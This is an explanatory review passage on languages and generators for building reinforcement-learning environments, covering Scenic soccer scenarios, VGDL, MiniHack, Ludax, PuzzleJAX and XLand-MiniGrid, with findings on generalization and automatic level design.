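*Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Azad, Kim et al., 2021) connects Scenic to Google Research Football, a soccer simulator. Its benchmark of 32 scenarios includes 13 short games, nine defensive and four offensive. Each program specifies where the players start, and also how they behave if the simulator's built-in players don't do what the scenario needs. In one scenario, the built-in attackers passed the ball around instead of crossing it into the penalty area, so the researchers wrote a crossing behavior.

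Agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, for 5 million steps, and training was repeated ten times per scenario. The agent earned 1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, and a short game ended with the first goal. Agents averaged about 0.5 in an easy crossing scenario and learned almost nothing in a hard one.

Azad and colleagues then changed the starting positions but kept the formations and behaviors. An agent that averaged about 0.6 in a pass-and-shoot scenario failed when the same play started on the other side of the field. Performance fell noticeably in most offensive scenarios, but much less in several defensive ones. They suspect the defensive agents did better because their training programs used wider ranges of starting positions. The results fit that explanation, but attacking and defending also differ in other ways. Comparing narrow and wide training ranges on the same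 scenario would be a better test.

They also used Scenic to find and repair a weakness in an existing agent. The agent won full games by an average of 6.99 goals, but it averaged only 0.1 in a scenario with unmarked teammates near the opponent's goal. After 5 million steps of further training on a mirror image of that scenario, it averaged 0.67 on the original.

Finally, they wrote rough soccer strategies in Scenic for five scenarios and recorded 8,000 samples of play from each. Agents that first imitated these recordings and then trained with PPO did significantly better than agents trained with PPO alone in three scenarios and about the same in the other two.

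### Arcade games and dungeons

Scenic leaves the physics to a simulator. A game description language also defines what happens when objects meet. In the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), one file lists the game's objects, the effects of collisions and the conditions for winning and losing, and another draws a level in text characters. The collision rules for the key-and-door world might be:

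```
nokey key     > transformTo stype=withkey killSecond=True
nokey door    > stepBack
door withkey  > killSprite
avatar lava   > killSprite
goal avatar   > killSprite scoreChange=1
```

When the agent touches a key, the key disappears and the agent changes from a `nokey` object into a `withkey` object, which can remove the door. VGDL thus stores the agent's progress in the agent's object type.

The General Video Game AI framework contains more than 160 games written in VGDL. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) trained three algorithms on eight of these games for a million frames each. The agents learned on most of the games, and an algorithm that ran 12 copies of the game in parallel usually did best. Training used only the first of each game's five levels, so the learning curves don't show whether the agents could play the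 others.

A VGDL program can also serve as a hypothesis. The agent in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) watches a game and looks for the VGDL programs that best explain what it sees.

MiniHack uses the language that developers of the dungeon game NetHack use to describe its levels. The language has variables, loops and random choices, and a single command can generate a maze. Another command, `REPLACE_TERRAIN:(0,0,10,10),'.','L',5%`, turns 5% of the floor squares in an area into lava. Environment designers can use NetHack's more than 580 types of monster and 450 items, which already have rules for how they interact. A separate Python component defines rewards by assigning values to events such as eating an apple.

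Random terrain can make a level impossible. If each square has an independent 5% chance of becoming lava, a corridor ten squares long and one square wide contains lava 40% of the time.

Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021), in *MiniHack the Planet*, estimate that MiniHack runs about 16 times as fast as a widely used set of Atari games. They tested a general learning algorithm and two methods designed for exploration. All three solved a small version of a task with a key and a locked room, but none solved the large version. In a world of connected rooms, adding locked doors, monsters and lava together stopped all learning. The results are for 2021 algorithms that started with no knowledge of the game.

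Language models can write programs in several of these languages. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares models of different sizes at writing Scenic programs, and *Game Generation via Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system that writes VGDL rules and levels from a prompt. But valid syntax doesn't guarantee a playable game. According to *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026), earlier work found that models such as GPT-4 often invent interactions that conflict with a game's physics.

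### Games compiled for graphics processors

A learner may need billions of steps, and a graphics processor can run thousands of copies of a game at once if the code is suited to parallel execution. Two recent languages generate such code automatically using JAX, a Python library for fast parallel computation.

Todd, Padula and colleagues (2025), in *Ludax*, cover two-player board games without hidden information, in which players place, move and capture pieces. A program describes the board, the starting position, the legal moves and the end of the game. The board game Yavalath needs only two rules for the end:

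```
(if (line "token" 4) (mover win))
(if (line "token" 3) (mover lose))
```

Ludax checks the rules in order, so four in a row wins even though it contains three in a row. Changing a number or the board's size creates a new game, which makes it easy to write families of related games.

The Ludax compiler turns each small condition into a function and combines these functions into a complete game. It also lists every possible line of four in advance so that the game can check them all at once. Array sizes must stay fixed during play, so Ludax keeps a fixed list of actions and marks the illegal ones.

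On ten games, Ludax ran between 3 and 450 times as fast as Ludii, an older and more general language, when Ludii supplied data in the fixed format that learners need. Hand-written code for Reversi was somewhat faster than Ludax, but using it shortened a three-hour training run by about 1.5%, because the neural network accounted for most of the running time. Agents trained in the two versions played about equally well.

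Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleJAX*, did the same for PuzzleScript, a language for puzzles on a grid. Its programs consist of rewrite rules, such as this one for pushing a crate:

```
[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]
```

If the player moves towards a neighboring crate, the crate moves the same way. The engine applies each rule until it has no further effect, so a few rules can produce gravity or spreading fire. The new versions ran 2 to 16 times as fast as the original and gave access to more than 2,500 existing games.

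On a small selection of these games, simple search did better than reinforcement learning. Breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences of moves before longer ones, completely solved half of them. The learning agents earned a reward for getting closer to the winning condition, which sometimes misled them. In a game where the player must build stairs to reach a door, an agent would walk to the spot directly below the door and get stuck. Language models also did poorly, but they had no memory of their earlier moves and couldn't undo a mistake. Earle and colleagues say the language model results need updating with newer models.

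### Millions of tasks with hidden rules

People wrote the puzzles in PuzzleJAX one at a time, whereas *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) generates tasks by sampling the rules as well as the layouts. A production rule turns objects into other objects, such as one that replaces a blue pyramid and an adjacent purple square with a red circle. A goal tests a condition, such as whether the red circle is next to a green one. With ten colors and seven shapes there are 70 kinds of object, so there are more than 160,000 possible rules just for turning two different objects into a third.

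The generator works backward:

1. It picks a goal at random, which requires certain objects.
2. It samples rules that produce those objects, then rules that produce the ingredients, and so on. The result is a tree of rules.
3. It places only the objects at the ends of the branches in the grid.
4. It adds distractor rules, which use up needed objects without producing anything useful.

The agent in the experiments doesn't know the rules or the goal. It gets repeated trials at the same task, with the objects in new places each time, and has to discover what works. Nikulin and colleagues trained a network with memory on many such tasks, so that it could adapt to a new task by remembering earlier trials, without changing its weights. This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning.

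They published sets of one to three million tasks, with up to 18 rules per task. Training reached nearly six million steps per second on several processors, so a trillion steps takes about two days. Even after a trillion steps, the agent performed well below the best possible level on the most varied set, especially on the harder tasks.

In another test, the researchers removed some types of goal from training and then tested the agent on tasks with those goals. The agent did much worse on those tasks, even in the simplest set, where tasks require no production rules. The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of variety, because a million tasks can share just a few types of goal.

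### Worlds outside the distribution

An agent trains only on worlds its program can generate. If the key-and-door program always puts both keys in the first room, the agent has no reason to learn to look for a key anywhere else. Testing the agent on new layouts from the same program won't reveal this gap, so a tester needs a second program with different assumptions, as in the soccer study.

A small sample of worlds can also be too narrow for an agent to learn skills that generalize. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes a standard test with Procgen, a collection of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. The agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps, or on 500 harder levels for 200 million, and then plays levels from the full distribution. It averages 125,000 or 400,000 steps on each training level, so it has plenty of opportunity to memorize them.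 In all 16 games, PPO does significantly worse on the test levels than on the training levels.

How often a situation occurs also affects what an agent learns. Suppose one layout in a thousand has a narrow passage between lava tiles. An agent that always fails there loses only 0.1% of its average success rate, so it gains little by learning to cross. An author can raise the share of such layouts to 10%. Fremont and colleagues did something similar with their car detector, which had trouble with cars that partly hid one another. They replaced some training images with images of such cars, and the detector improved greatly on them and did no worse on ordinary images.

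Software can also select difficult worlds. Samvelyan and colleagues used MiniHack to test PAIRED, an algorithm in which one network designs levels and two agents play them. The designer's reward is the second agent's return minus the first's, an estimate of how much better the first agent could have done. A designer rewarded only for making the first agent fail could wall off the goal. Under PAIRED, an impossible level yields no reward because both agents score 0, while a level on which the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.9 yields 0.7. Although the designer could place only four objects (walls, lava, monsters or locked doors) in a 5 × 5 room, the first agent improved on larger levels with several rooms that it had never trained on. But a solvable level that defeats both agents also yields no reward, so PAIRED can miss useful levels that are still too hard for them.
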